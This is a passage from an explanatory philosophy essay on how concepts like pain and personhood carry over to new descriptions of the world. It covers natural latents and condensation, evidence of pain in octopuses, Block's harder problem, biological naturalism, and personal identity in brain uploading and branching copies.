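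Yudkowsky adds a third option for people who have built a theory on a mistake. Suppose they believed heat was a fluid called caloric, and decided that the fluid was what made warmth good. When scientists abandon caloric, these people could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, or give up on warmth. The third option is to go back to the feeling they had about warmth before the theory, and attach it to the correct account of heat. He would say the same to someone who held that goodness is whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God.

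It isn't obvious how far back to go. His character Alice believes that property should change hands only by consent, and then begins to wonder whether anyone can own atoms. No factual error led her to her theory, so she may reasonably prefer to carry it over unchanged. Going back can also lose something good. Belief in souls that God loves equally helped produce the movement against slavery, so people who undid every step that depended on that belief might also undo their opposition to slavery. But going back does suit someone who ignored a dog's yelping because of a theory that only beings with souls can suffer. If she gives up the theory, she can return to how she felt about the dog before she heard of it.

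### Limiting the candidates

None of this makes the map unique, but restricting its form in advance can narrow the options. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation between two sets of features, in which each feature in one set is a fixed weighted sum of the features in the other.

That is a strong restriction. The factory's four features allow 16 combinations, of which only two, the rube and the blegg, are familiar. Without a rule, each of the other 14 would need its own verdict, as with the woman's undecided cases. If the rule has to be a weighted sum, the manager needs to judge only three objects, each like a rube except that one is furred, one is egg-shaped and one glows. If he accepts the furred one and the glowing one but not the egg, all the weight must go to shape, so anything cubic counts. He might then refuse to count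 a blue cube, because he wanted things that are both red and cubic. No set of weights fits all four verdicts, so he would learn that the restriction was wrong.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

A more ambitious idea is that some concepts are already in every adequate model, so nobody has to choose how to translate them. This is far from guaranteed. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* concedes that a person and a neural network could in principle make similar predictions without any faithful mapping between their concepts, though it does not expect this.

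Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which translation is certain to be possible. A latent variable is a hidden quantity that a model uses to explain what someone observes. They call one natural over two observations if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent variable, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent variable from either observation alone.

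A raffle ticket and its stub have the same number but different smudges. The number meets both conditions, because you can read it from either piece, and the smudges on one piece don't help you predict the smudges on the other. Their example from physics is a gas in equilibrium, where you can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and distant chunks are otherwise approximately independent.

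Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and that each has a latent variable that mediates between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition, meaning that she can work it out from either observation alone. If her variable meets this condition, it is part of what the two observations have in common. Everything they have in common must pass through Bob's variable, so his variable determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either the first observation or the second as his latent variable. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if she can work it out from each observation alone.

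The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always match. Given one batch of flips, the average uncertainty about the other batch's result is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

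The theorem does not tolerate small differences in prediction in the same way. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are very close but their natural latents don't carry approximately the same information. One suggested repair is for both agents to look for latents that are natural over the true distribution of events, which neither can observe directly. This matters for the woman because she adopted the particle description for its better predictions. She can apply the theorem only where her old description predicted just as well.

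Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be read off each observation and the observations are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a looser, "stochastic" natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, to a comparable approximation. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. Their first proof of the conjecture had a fatal flaw. They published a new proof in August 2026, and *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now carries a note announcing it.

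Pain may fail the conditions. If the two observations are what a person says and whether she guards the injury, redundancy requires that each alone reveal the pain, but in asymbolia the two can conflict. Other observations might do better, but a commenter on *Natural Latents* objected more generally that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. Whether an alien's wound hurts seems to be one of them.

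### Which questions the concepts have to answer

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers more cases than natural latents, because it allows many concepts at once, each about a different part of the data. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If questions about fluids and about populations both need differential equations, the equations can go in a separate notebook with both tags, so that the clerk fetches them only once for a visitor who asks both.

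*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example in which a coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic. Each word carries two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. If each word is stored in its own notebook, answering a question about two words requires reading four bits. If the topic has its own notebook, it requires only three, the minimum possible. So anyone who organizes these data efficiently will end up with the concept "animal or tool".

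Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organizing the same data must approximately correspond. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Perfection is demanding, though, because a single observation within a concept's scope has to be enough to determine the concept, as when one word is enough to reveal the topic.

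Demski warns that nearly perfect organization isn't always possible, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a looser match, using the example of a path that goes up or down at random at each step. One person might summarize the path by its height at the midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Another might cut it at slightly different places. The two sets of heights don't match one to one, but a few heights from one set give a good estimate of each height in the other. Similarly, De Blanc's middle cell matched two old cells about equally well.

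The concepts also depend on which questions are asked, much as causal classes depend on a chosen outcome. *Elementary Condensation* scored concepts from small language models, and those that recurred in the openings of children's stories included "once upon a time there was a". The same method found nothing worth sharing in random stretches of web text, and the paper suggests that word positions may have been the wrong thing to ask about. It does not yet test the theorem's main claim, that two good sets of concepts agree.

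*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes this dependence further, proposing that creatures' models of the world share structure where their ways of life overlap and differ where they don't, so neither a bat's model nor a bee's is the correct one. This is a reason to doubt that an alien would have our concept of pain. It is less of an obstacle for the woman, because she is translating between two descriptions of her own and can include "does it hurt?" among the questions for both. But the agreement theorems assume that both descriptions start from the same data, and she has no agreed answers to that question for the octopus or the alien.

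## Pain in animals, uploads and aliens

Octopuses can't report pain, but researchers can observe what they do to end the state they are in. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published experiments on octopuses that used a standard test of lasting pain in mammals, which checks whether an animal later avoids a place it associates with an injury and prefers a place it associates with relief.

Crook put pygmy octopuses in a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other. She let each octopus explore and noted which chamber it preferred. The next day she injected one arm of each octopus with either dilute acetic acid (eight octopuses) or salt water (seven), then confined the octopus to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Five or six hours later, the octopuses given acid avoided that chamber, while those given salt water had not changed their preference.

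In a second experiment, octopuses received acid or salt water before spending time in their preferred chamber. All of them then received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before spending time in the other chamber. Only the acid group came to prefer the lidocaine chamber. Lidocaine numbs the injection site without acting on the brain, so it probably wasn't enjoyable in itself.

The octopuses with acid in an arm also groomed the spot with their beaks for the full 20 minutes and stripped off a patch of skin. In tissue from dead octopuses, Crook recorded from the nerves that link the arms to the brain. Acid triggered activity in these nerves that lasted more than half an hour, and lidocaine quickly stopped it.

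A reflex could make an octopus pull its arm away from acid, but it couldn't make the octopus avoid a wall pattern hours later. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, point out that people who touch a hot stove start to withdraw the hand before they feel any pain. If so, the power to make a creature recoil doesn't belong to pain, although the earlier comparison of human, octopus and alien included it. The robot lawnmower then no longer qualifies, since recoiling was all it shared with the others. The remaining candidates are the power to make a creature tend its wound, either alone or together with the power to make it avoid the cause in future.

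Schnell, Browning and colleagues observe in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that no group in the second experiment received acid followed by salt water instead of lidocaine. The octopuses may therefore have gone to the lidocaine chamber only to get away from the one they associated with acid. That would still be evidence that they found the acid unpleasant, but not that they valued the relief.

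*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) argues that molluscs lack the neural architecture for pain. Octopuses that have lost the upper part of the brain can no longer learn to reject objects that come with electric shocks, but the paper questions whether such learning is a sign of pain. Its argument depends on a theory of which neural circuits a feeling needs, and there is no agreed theory of this.

### Eight markers

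Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for the UK government. They looked for eight markers of sentience, the capacity to have feelings:

1. receptors that respond to damage or the threat of it
2. brain regions that combine information from several senses
3. nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions
4. responses to damage that change with painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own equivalents
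5. trade-offs between avoiding a threat and getting a reward
6. flexible protection of an injury, such as tending the wound
7. learning to connect damage with something else, or to avoid it in a new way
8. signs that an injured animal values a painkiller or anaesthetic

High confidence in seven or eight markers counts as very strong evidence, in five or six as strong, and in three or four as substantial. Laboratory rats would meet all eight and jellyfish none. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. Where an animal fell short, the reason was always a lack of studies rather than good evidence that it failed.

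On 19 November 2021 the government extended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to octopuses, crabs and their relatives, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The review team later became less confident in the eighth marker because of the gap in Crook's experiment. A later version of their update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, reports six markers in octopuses, which makes the evidence strong rather than very strong.

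To convert a score of six out of eight into a probability, we would need to know how often animals that feel nothing meet each marker, but the clearest examples of such animals, like jellyfish, meet none. The markers also overlap. The fourth and eighth both concern painkillers, so a single experiment can count towards both. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell, 2025) defends the use of a threshold but suggests revisions to reduce false positives.

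Crook's experiments identify pain by what causes it and what it makes an animal do, so no account fits them better than the functional one, though the account based on shared causal powers fits them equally well. A follower of Lewis or Kim could also accept the results as evidence that some state fills the pain role in octopuses, and would then want to know which state it is.

The review draws on several accounts. Its scoring resembles a property cluster, since an animal needs enough of the markers but no particular one. For Boyd, the cluster helps define the kind, whereas Birch and colleagues use the markers as evidence of a feeling they define separately. They accept that other mammals are sentient largely because mammals have a neocortex like ours, which is an argument from similar realizers. They say this strategy works less well for birds and starts to fail for fish, and that there may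 be several neurological routes to sentience. They rely on common descent when they infer that nautiluses have damage receptors because simpler molluscs do.

### Block's harder problem

All these methods start from humans, so they provide less evidence about creatures that are less like us. *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block 2002) considers an extreme case, the android Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours, so the state corresponding to pain makes him moan, for example. But the silicon mechanisms behind those states share with ours only properties that a toaster also has.

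Block assumes that consciousness is real and that no definition in terms of function captures it. He also assumes, as a default, that it has some scientific nature. His argument then has four steps:

1. We have no reason to think that a being like Data is impossible.
2. Data's functional likeness to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it.
3. Being physically different from us is not, by itself, enough to justify believing that he isn't conscious.
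4. We have no conception of what evidence would justify a belief either way.

To illustrate step 2, Block imagines a duplicate in which the sort of neural state that regulates our pituitary gland plays the role of pain. We don't feel that state, so discovering it in this role would weaken the case for thinking that the duplicate feels pain. Data's design rules out discoveries like this.

Block offers no argument for step 4 and hopes that readers will find it obvious. He thinks the difficulty arises because the science of consciousness has to begin with humans. Suppose researchers found that human consciousness consists in a certain rhythm of brain activity. They could look for that rhythm in a silicon brain, but if it were missing, they would not know whether the silicon brain was unconscious or conscious in some other way.

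A physicalist could say that pain is "the human state or Data's state", or that it is the functional role the two states share. Block thinks either view might be true, but that we could have no good reason to believe either. We accept that water is H2O because this explains things, such as why ice floats. Lists of different realizers rarely explain anything this way. Water freezes by forming a lattice and molten glass hardens without one, but scientists don't define freezing as "forming a lattice or hardening without one". Identifying pain with the shared role has a different problem. Suppose psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher. Defining pain by its commonsense role might explain why it makes people moan but not why it changes the pitch they hear, and there is no good reason to explain these two effects differently.

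Block also disagrees with Kim here. Block can accept separate sciences of human and machine thought that share only the word "thought". But if a human and a machine both feel something, he thinks what they share is real and must have a scientific basis.

Brian McLaughlin objects that physical similarity counts for more than function when we attribute feelings. We are sure that a baby is conscious although it does little that adults do, and a robot that behaved just like the baby would not convince us. Block replies that the android Data might share a physical property with us, either a disjunctive one or the functional role. This reply is weak by itself, because any two things share some disjunctive property. Block's better point is that Data can tell us whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow, so he has an internal structure that corresponds to our whole space of colour experiences.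 This makes him more like us than saying "ouch" when pricked with a pin would.

The case for feeling is stronger in an upload than in Data, because an upload reproduces the organization of a brain in much more detail. If pain made sounds seem higher to the original person, it would do the same for the upload, so Block's objection about pitch does little to undermine a theory that identifies pain with this more detailed role. But, as with the robot that guards its damaged arm, evidence from humans can't show whether the brain's organization or its nerve cells make a state hurt. The case is weaker for the alien than for Data, since all anyone knows is that the alien recoils and tends its wounds.

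### Is there a fact to find?

David Papineau accepts that we can't settle whether a silicon duplicate feels anything, and he attributes this to vagueness in the concept of feeling. People pick out a feeling by having it or remembering it. In a human, this picks out both a functional state and a particular physical state, and nothing about the concept determines which one it refers to. The concept is therefore too vague to classify a duplicate that has the functional state without the physical one. Similarly, suppose that villagers have always called one building "the big house", and it has both the highest roof and the most rooms. If someone builds a house with a higher roof and fewer rooms, measuring the two won't settle which is the big house, because the villagers' use of the name never determined whether it referred to height or number of rooms.

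Block argues, correctly, that our ignorance about Data, even if nothing could remedy it, is no reason to think that there is no fact about him. But Papineau's argument starts from how the concept gets its meaning, not from ignorance. To answer it, someone would have to show that the concept favours one of the two states.

Papineau's conclusion is hard to accept for pain. People can accept that there is no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but a burn seems either to hurt or not to, at least for whoever has it. Papineau would probably reply that this conviction comes from imagining feelings as something extra that either accompanies a physical state or doesn't. If he is right, the woman with the particle description could know everything about an upload and still have to decide whether to count it as being in pain.

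Peter Carruthers argues in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) that once we know how an animal's mind works, there is no further fact about whether it is conscious. He thinks human experiences are conscious when their contents are available throughout the mind for reasoning, memory, decisions and speech. Animals share this organization to varying degrees. But we apply the concept of felt experience first to our own states, and nothing determines how to extend it to minds that are organized differently.

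Carruthers still thinks that we should take animals into account. We can find out what an animal wants and which states it will work to end, and he thinks ethics can rely on this without settling whether the animal is conscious. On this view, Crook's experiments provide much of what we need to know about octopuses.

This makes ethics more practical, but it also changes what people are asked to care about, since a robot might work to end a state that doesn't hurt. If having goals is enough, the woman also needs a rule for which systems have goals, which could be as hard to find as a rule for pain.

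Browning and Birch, in *Animal sentience*, still treat sentience as a scientific question. Researchers have found ways to separate conscious from unconscious vision in people, and Browning and Birch want similar methods for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In the meantime, they recommend precaution, so in practice they agree with Carruthers that policy should not wait.

### Does feeling need living tissue?

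Block returned to the subject in a 2025 article, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, and on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026. He argues that people who expect conscious computers assume that performing the right computations is enough, when the biological mechanisms that perform them in us may matter too. His 2002 paper describes two computers that perform identical computations, one with electricity and the other with a moving fluid. Whether an upload can be in pain depends on whether pain is more like adding, which both computers can do, or more like containing fluid, which only one does.

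Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that computation is not sufficient for consciousness, which depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls this probably the most developed case for biological naturalism, a view its author had previously thought poorly motivated.

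A familiar argument against conscious computers is that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one participant replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Another agrees, but has not seen a compelling argument that consciousness is like adding. The argument seems to stand there, since each side's example works only if one already accepts that side's view of consciousness.

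Seth's critics question which properties of living things matter for consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the approach but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, arguing that it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made from, given hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports a biological view but thinks Seth is probably wrong to build it on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its inputs.

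In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological views into two types and finds neither entirely compelling. The first type holds that familiar computers can't do something that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. This is partly a prediction about engineering, and an upload that worked as defined would count against it. The second holds that a computer could do everything relevant and still feel nothing. Its defenders need to explain why the material matters if it makes no difference to what the system does. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a response to Block, suggests that there may be no mechanism that only biology could supply, since it is difficult to name one.

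David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for functional sufficiency. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. If chips can't support feeling, her pains must either vanish suddenly when a single cell is replaced or fade gradually. But she would go on saying that her burned hand hurts as much as ever, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own pain. The argument challenges the biological view but doesn't refute it, because the chips guarantee that she will keep saying the same things, so we can't tell from what she says whether she still feels anything.

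However, Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a book on Block's philosophy quotes his case of a billion people who communicate with one another and control an artificial body by radio. For an hour, the whole system might be functionally equivalent to you, but Block thinks there is some reason to doubt that it feels anything. Many people share that doubt, though nobody has experience judging whether something that large has a mind.

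If feeling needs living tissue, the woman has a reason to accept a classification that functionalists reject. The human and the octopus would qualify, the upload would not, and the alien might if it is alive in the relevant sense. She would still lack a complete rule, since oak trees are alive too.

### Five accounts and four cases

The table applies each account to the four cases, assuming that the human, the octopus and the alien have just been injured and that the upload is receiving the signals of an injury.

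| Account | Human | Octopus | Upload | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Functional role** | Yes: human pain is the model for the role | Probably: it tends the wound and avoids the place, which fits all but a very detailed role | Yes, if the role is no more detailed than the emulation and doesn't require a body | Only on a coarse role, because its wiring differs throughout |
| **Structure-specific realizers** | Yes: the human realizer is present | Yes, as octopus pain, if some octopus state fills the role | Yes as a member of its own type; no by the human standard, because it has no nerve cells | Yes, as alien pain, if some state fills the role in its species |
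| **Shared causal powers** | Yes: its state has the powers to cause wound care and learned avoidance | Yes: Crook found both effects | Yes, if its state would have these effects in a suitable body | Yes if wound care is enough; no if pain also needs the power to cause learned avoidance |
| **Property cluster** | Yes: the usual properties occur together because of a common mechanism | Probably: it has many of the properties, but the mechanism may differ | Yes if the mechanism is a form of organization; no if it includes nerve cells | Unclear: nobody knows its mechanism or most of its properties |
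| **Causal history** | Yes: selection favoured guarding injuries | Yes if similar selection is enough; doubtful if pain must come from a common ancestor | Yes: its makers copied a brain for what it does | Yes if its response evolved to protect it; no if pain requires shared descent |

Every account includes the octopus on at least one reasonable reading, so the evidence about octopuses matters whichever account is right. New evidence about the upload's behaviour would hardly help, because by assumption it behaves as the original person would. It remains open whether a missing body, a different type of structure or a lack of cells makes a difference. Ordinary research could help most with the alien. If it learned to avoid whatever had injured it, both candidate sets of powers would include it.

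A "yes" in the table means that the state counts as pain according to that account. Only someone who accepts the account as a theory of feeling can conclude from a "yes" that the state hurts.

### Must pain be a natural kind to matter?

If Corns is right that pain is not a scientific kind, that may raise the question of whether it is a mistake to care about pain as such. A category can be a good natural kind without mattering morally. Vertebrates, for example, share a common ancestor and many traits, and the UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006 protected them and no invertebrates. But having a backbone isn't what makes it wrong to hurt something, so evidence about octopuses and crabs could be a reason to change the law.

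A category can also matter without being a natural kind. Birch and colleagues place pain in a broader group of negative feelings that includes fear, thirst, cold and boredom. Few scientific laws probably apply to all of these, but they all feel bad, which is a reason to care about them. Similarly, a parent has reason to lock away both antifreeze, which damages the kidneys, and sleeping pills, which can stop a person's breathing in an overdose, whether or not the two have a common chemistry.

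Whether bad feelings form a natural kind matters more when we have to identify new cases. Poisons make people ill whatever their chemistry, so a doctor can recognize poisoning before knowing the mechanism. A bad feeling is harder to recognize in a creature that can't describe it. If all bad feelings had a single mechanism, we could look for it in an octopus or an alien. Otherwise, we have to rely on more general similarities to humans, and those similarities may not be what makes a state hurt.

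Kim would say that only the concept of pain links an alien's pain-like state to human pain. Block would reply that if both states hurt, they have something more in common, whether or not science has found it. On Papineau's view, there may be no fact about whether the alien's state hurts, and people would have to decide how far their concern extends.

She can take precautions before settling any of this, more easily in some cases than in others. Birch and colleagues found no way to kill octopuses that was both humane and practical on a large scale, but fishing crews could adopt a more humane method if someone developed one that worked at sea. Whoever runs an upload can avoid sending it the signals of a burned hand. The alien is harder to help, because a drug that relieves human pain might do nothing for it, or poison it.

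## Persons as brains, uploads and copies

People don't usually care whether Tuesday's headache is the same one they had on Monday, but if a man goes into hospital on Monday, his wife cares very much whether the man who comes out on Tuesday is the same person. So if the woman with the particle description also wants people to stay alive, she needs two rules. One must sort micro-configurations into persons and everything else. The other must determine whether a configuration today and another in thirty years belong to the same person.

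### Who counts as a person

In the 1690s John Locke defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself" at different times and places. He called "person" a forensic term, because people use it to decide who deserves reward or punishment. To punish the right person, for example, a judge asks whether the prisoner is the one who stole the horse.

Locke's definition doesn't mention what a person is made of, so it defines persons by function and includes any system that can reason and think of itself as having a past. Its forensic purpose also gives a reason for choosing these capacities, since there is little point in punishing something that can't connect itself with what it did. But people also use the word "person" to identify whom they must protect, and that includes newborn babies, who can't be held responsible for anything.

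Mary Anne Warren's *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* is concerned with which beings should be protected. She imagines a space traveller who meets unknown beings and has to work out whether they are people. Signs of culture would be good evidence that they are, but their absence would not show that they aren't. She suggests five central traits: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate, and having a concept of oneself. She doesn't require all five and thinks the first two might well be enough, but she is certain that a being with none of them is not a person.

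Five traits can be present or absent in 32 combinations. The eight that include both consciousness and reasoning count as persons and the one with no traits does not, which leaves 23 undecided. A newborn, who is conscious but cannot yet reason, is among the 23. Because consciousness is on the list, anyone who applies the list to an upload has to take a position on whether uploads feel anything.

In *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* (1976), Wiggins thinks such definitions leave out the animal. For him, a person is an animal of a kind whose typical members think, remember, make plans and conceive of themselves as having a past and a future. Dolphins might qualify, and so might a parrot whose behavior was amazing enough. Robots don't qualify, however cleverly they behave, but Wiggins does not deny that someone might one day synthesize a real animal. Because the definition refers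 to typical members, it covers newborns and people who have lost their memories. Wiggins says that the dancer Nijinsky was still the same man and the same person in the last stages of his madness, when friends played him the music of his old ballets to try to revive his memory.

Wiggins's main reason is that natural kinds give us something to discover. Research showed, for example, that certain small transparent fish were young conger eels. If someone takes several watches apart and mixes up the pieces when reassembling them, there may be nothing to discover about which watch is which, and we may have to decide. Almost everyone thinks their own identity can't be settled by a decision like that. He also sees a political danger. If persons are whatever fits a functional description, those in power could remake people by any means they liked, and as long as the results still fitted the description,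 nobody could complain that they had damaged anyone's personhood.

These are reasons to want persons to be animals, but they are weaker reasons to think that a reasoning upload isn't a person. If such an upload begged its owner not to delete it, "you are an artefact" would be a poor reply. Wiggins's rule does settle new cases, though. The woman would first look for species whose typical members reflect on themselves, then count every member of those species as a person.

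### What keeps a person going

Locke thought that a person lasts as long as her consciousness reaches back to her past actions. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler objected that she would then have done only what she can remember. The usual repair is to require only a chain of memories. A woman of eighty who has forgotten being ten still counts as the same person as the child if she remembers being forty and at forty remembered being ten.

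Butler also thought the memory account of personal identity circular, because remembering that I did something already presupposes that I was the one who did it. Wiggins answers that we can describe the memory without saying who did the remembered act. If someone remembers planting a particular fig tree, she is the person who planted it. The memory must also have the right cause, because a man may seem to remember locking his back door when a neighbour locked it after he had left.

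Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) added other links, such as the one between an intention and the later act that carries it out. Parfit called two stages of a life strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The threshold of half is a choice, but an ordinary life passes the test so easily that the exact figure hardly matters.

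Animalists, including Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon, think all this is irrelevant. Melin (2011), in *Animalism and Person as a Basic Sort*, presents their case through a man who permanently loses his higher mental capacities in an accident while his brainstem keeps him breathing. His family still visit him, and it seems absurd that one animal ended and another replaced it. Animalists conclude that the man is the animal and lasts as long as it does. On their view, being a person was a phase of his life, like being an infant or having a particular job.

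A further argument is that the human animal in your chair has a working brain, so it thinks. You think too, so unless there are two thinkers in the chair, you are that animal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "we are animals" leaves room for persons who are not animals, such as robots or angels, which distinguishes this view from Wiggins's. Animalism is therefore an account of how long beings like us last, not of which beings are persons. On Olson's view, if surgeons moved a woman's cerebrum into another body, she would stay behind, alive but mindless. This is an awkward consequence, because most people would say that she went with her cerebrum.

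### From brain to computer

Nobody has uploaded a person, or even a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that wiring maps of fly brains record how many connections each neuron has with others, but not exactly how strong or fast those connections are. Even so, in 2024 Shiu and colleagues got simple behaviours from a simulation that gave every neuron the same properties. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems put a simulated brain of 139,255 neurons into a simulated fly body. It walks and grooms but cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September, Google Research and its partners announced the largest brain map so far, of a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, in *A connectomics milestone*. A newer model from the Janelia research campus links a map of the nerve cord to all 96 leg muscles, and Xu (2026), in *China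 Science Daily*, reports that when the digital fly turns, some of its neurons show patterns like those in live flies. Realistic behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy, though. *The digital sphinx* (2026) got very realistic walking from a simulated fly body by connecting it to a worm's wiring map through a network trained to translate between them. In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues think faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons may be possible within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human one is probably a few decades away.

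Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that a good enough upload would be conscious, relying on his argument about replacing neurons with chips. But that doesn't settle whether someone survives uploading. An exact twin would have the same organization as you and the same sort of experiences, but if someone killed you, you would not survive as the twin.

Chalmers gives two arguments that lead to opposite conclusions about whether a person survives uploading. In one, technicians scan Dave's brain without harming it and start an upload, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to keep Dave's house and friends because he is Dave, while DigiDave seems to be a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the old brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. On this argument, a person does not survive a scan that destroys their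 brain.

In one thought experiment, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work identically, so that after 100 months none of the brain is left. No single month seems able to end him. If one did, the steps could be made smaller, down to one neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying. So Dave survives the whole process. If the process is then shortened to hours, to seconds, and finally to a single instant, he seems to survive the destructive scan too.

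The gradual argument has the form of the puzzle about the heap of sand, where removing one grain never seems to make the difference. The same reasoning would show that nobody ever goes bald, so the argument is better evidence that there is no particular moment of death than that Dave survives. Chalmers thinks the best reply to this objection is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace it plank by plank is the same ship, while a replica built from scratch arguably isn't. Wiley and Koene (2015) reject this contrast in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. Someone could agree with them that the two procedures are equivalent and conclude that neither is safe.

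Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving an upload but would hesitate before a destructive scan. A similar case is a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent that he dies. Among those who took a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent favoured survival and 22 per cent death. Among those who took a biological view, 12 per cent favoured survival and 70 per cent death. Since the duplicate is flesh and blood, much of the disagreement about uploading probably has little to do with computers.

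### One brain, two uploads

Suppose technicians scan Ruth's brain on Monday, which destroys it. On Tuesday they start two equally faithful emulations, A and B. Both remember Ruth's wedding, but by Wednesday A is furious about what happened and B finds it funny.

When a life branches, two later people, A and B, can each be psychologically continuous with Ruth but not with each other. They can't both be Ruth, because then A would be B, and A is furious while B isn't. Continuity holds between A and Ruth and between Ruth and B, but not between A and B, so unlike thermal equilibrium it isn't an equivalence relation. No rule based on continuity alone can therefore sort the stages of lives into separate persons once a life has branched.

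One response is to add that identity requires continuity without branching. On this view, Ruth ended on Monday, and A and B are two new persons. But if the technicians had started only A, A would be Ruth. So whether A is Ruth depends on what happens on another computer, just as on Lewis's view the madman's pain depended on other people. The closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to her, has the same problem. A and B are equally close to Ruth, so neither is Ruth. If the scan had left Ruth unharmed, she would have been her own closest continuer.

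Lewis held instead that two persons existed all along, one who became A and one who became B. They shared every stage until Monday, so on his view both are the original. But if the technicians had started a thousand copies, a thousand persons would have been sitting in Ruth's chair on Monday, and examining Ruth could not have revealed this.

Parfit rejected this. Suppose somebody deletes A after an hour. The person who became A wanted to survive, and it seems that she didn't, although B, who carries on, is continuous with everything she was on Monday. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that the two shared all their thoughts until the division, so neither could have had a wish about herself alone. They could only have wished "let us survive", which can come true if one of them does. This is consistent, but it means that Ruth was wrong about what she was hoping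 for.

Wiggins worked out how we would have to talk if people divided. His vocabulary gives three answers for Ruth:

- If persons are individuals who act separately, there have been three: Ruth, who ended, and then A and B.
- If a person is everything that grows out of one original life, there is one.
- If a person is a continuous path through the branches, there are two, the path from Ruth to A and the path from Ruth to B.

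The last answer is close to Lewis's. Wiggins objects that such paths are sums of momentary stages, and that most of what we say about people, such as that someone is a good goalkeeper, doesn't apply to a single stage. He would rather not stretch the concept to cover these cases. On his own account A and B are artefacts, so no person is left.

An animalist would say that Ruth died on Monday. A and B may be persons, but neither is Ruth. If the scan had been harmless, there would be three persons, and Ruth would be the living animal. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes being the same type from being the same token. Uploading preserves the type but loses the token, just as a new printing preserves a novel but not a particular copy that was destroyed. He argues that one may have good reason to accept this loss.

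A could instead come from gradual replacement and B from a stored file, with both in exactly the same state when they start. Someone who thinks the intermediate stages matter will say that only A is Ruth. Examining the two computers could not show this, so a rule that picks out A would have to depend on their histories, like the rule that separates Davidson from Swampman.

### Does it matter which one is Ruth?

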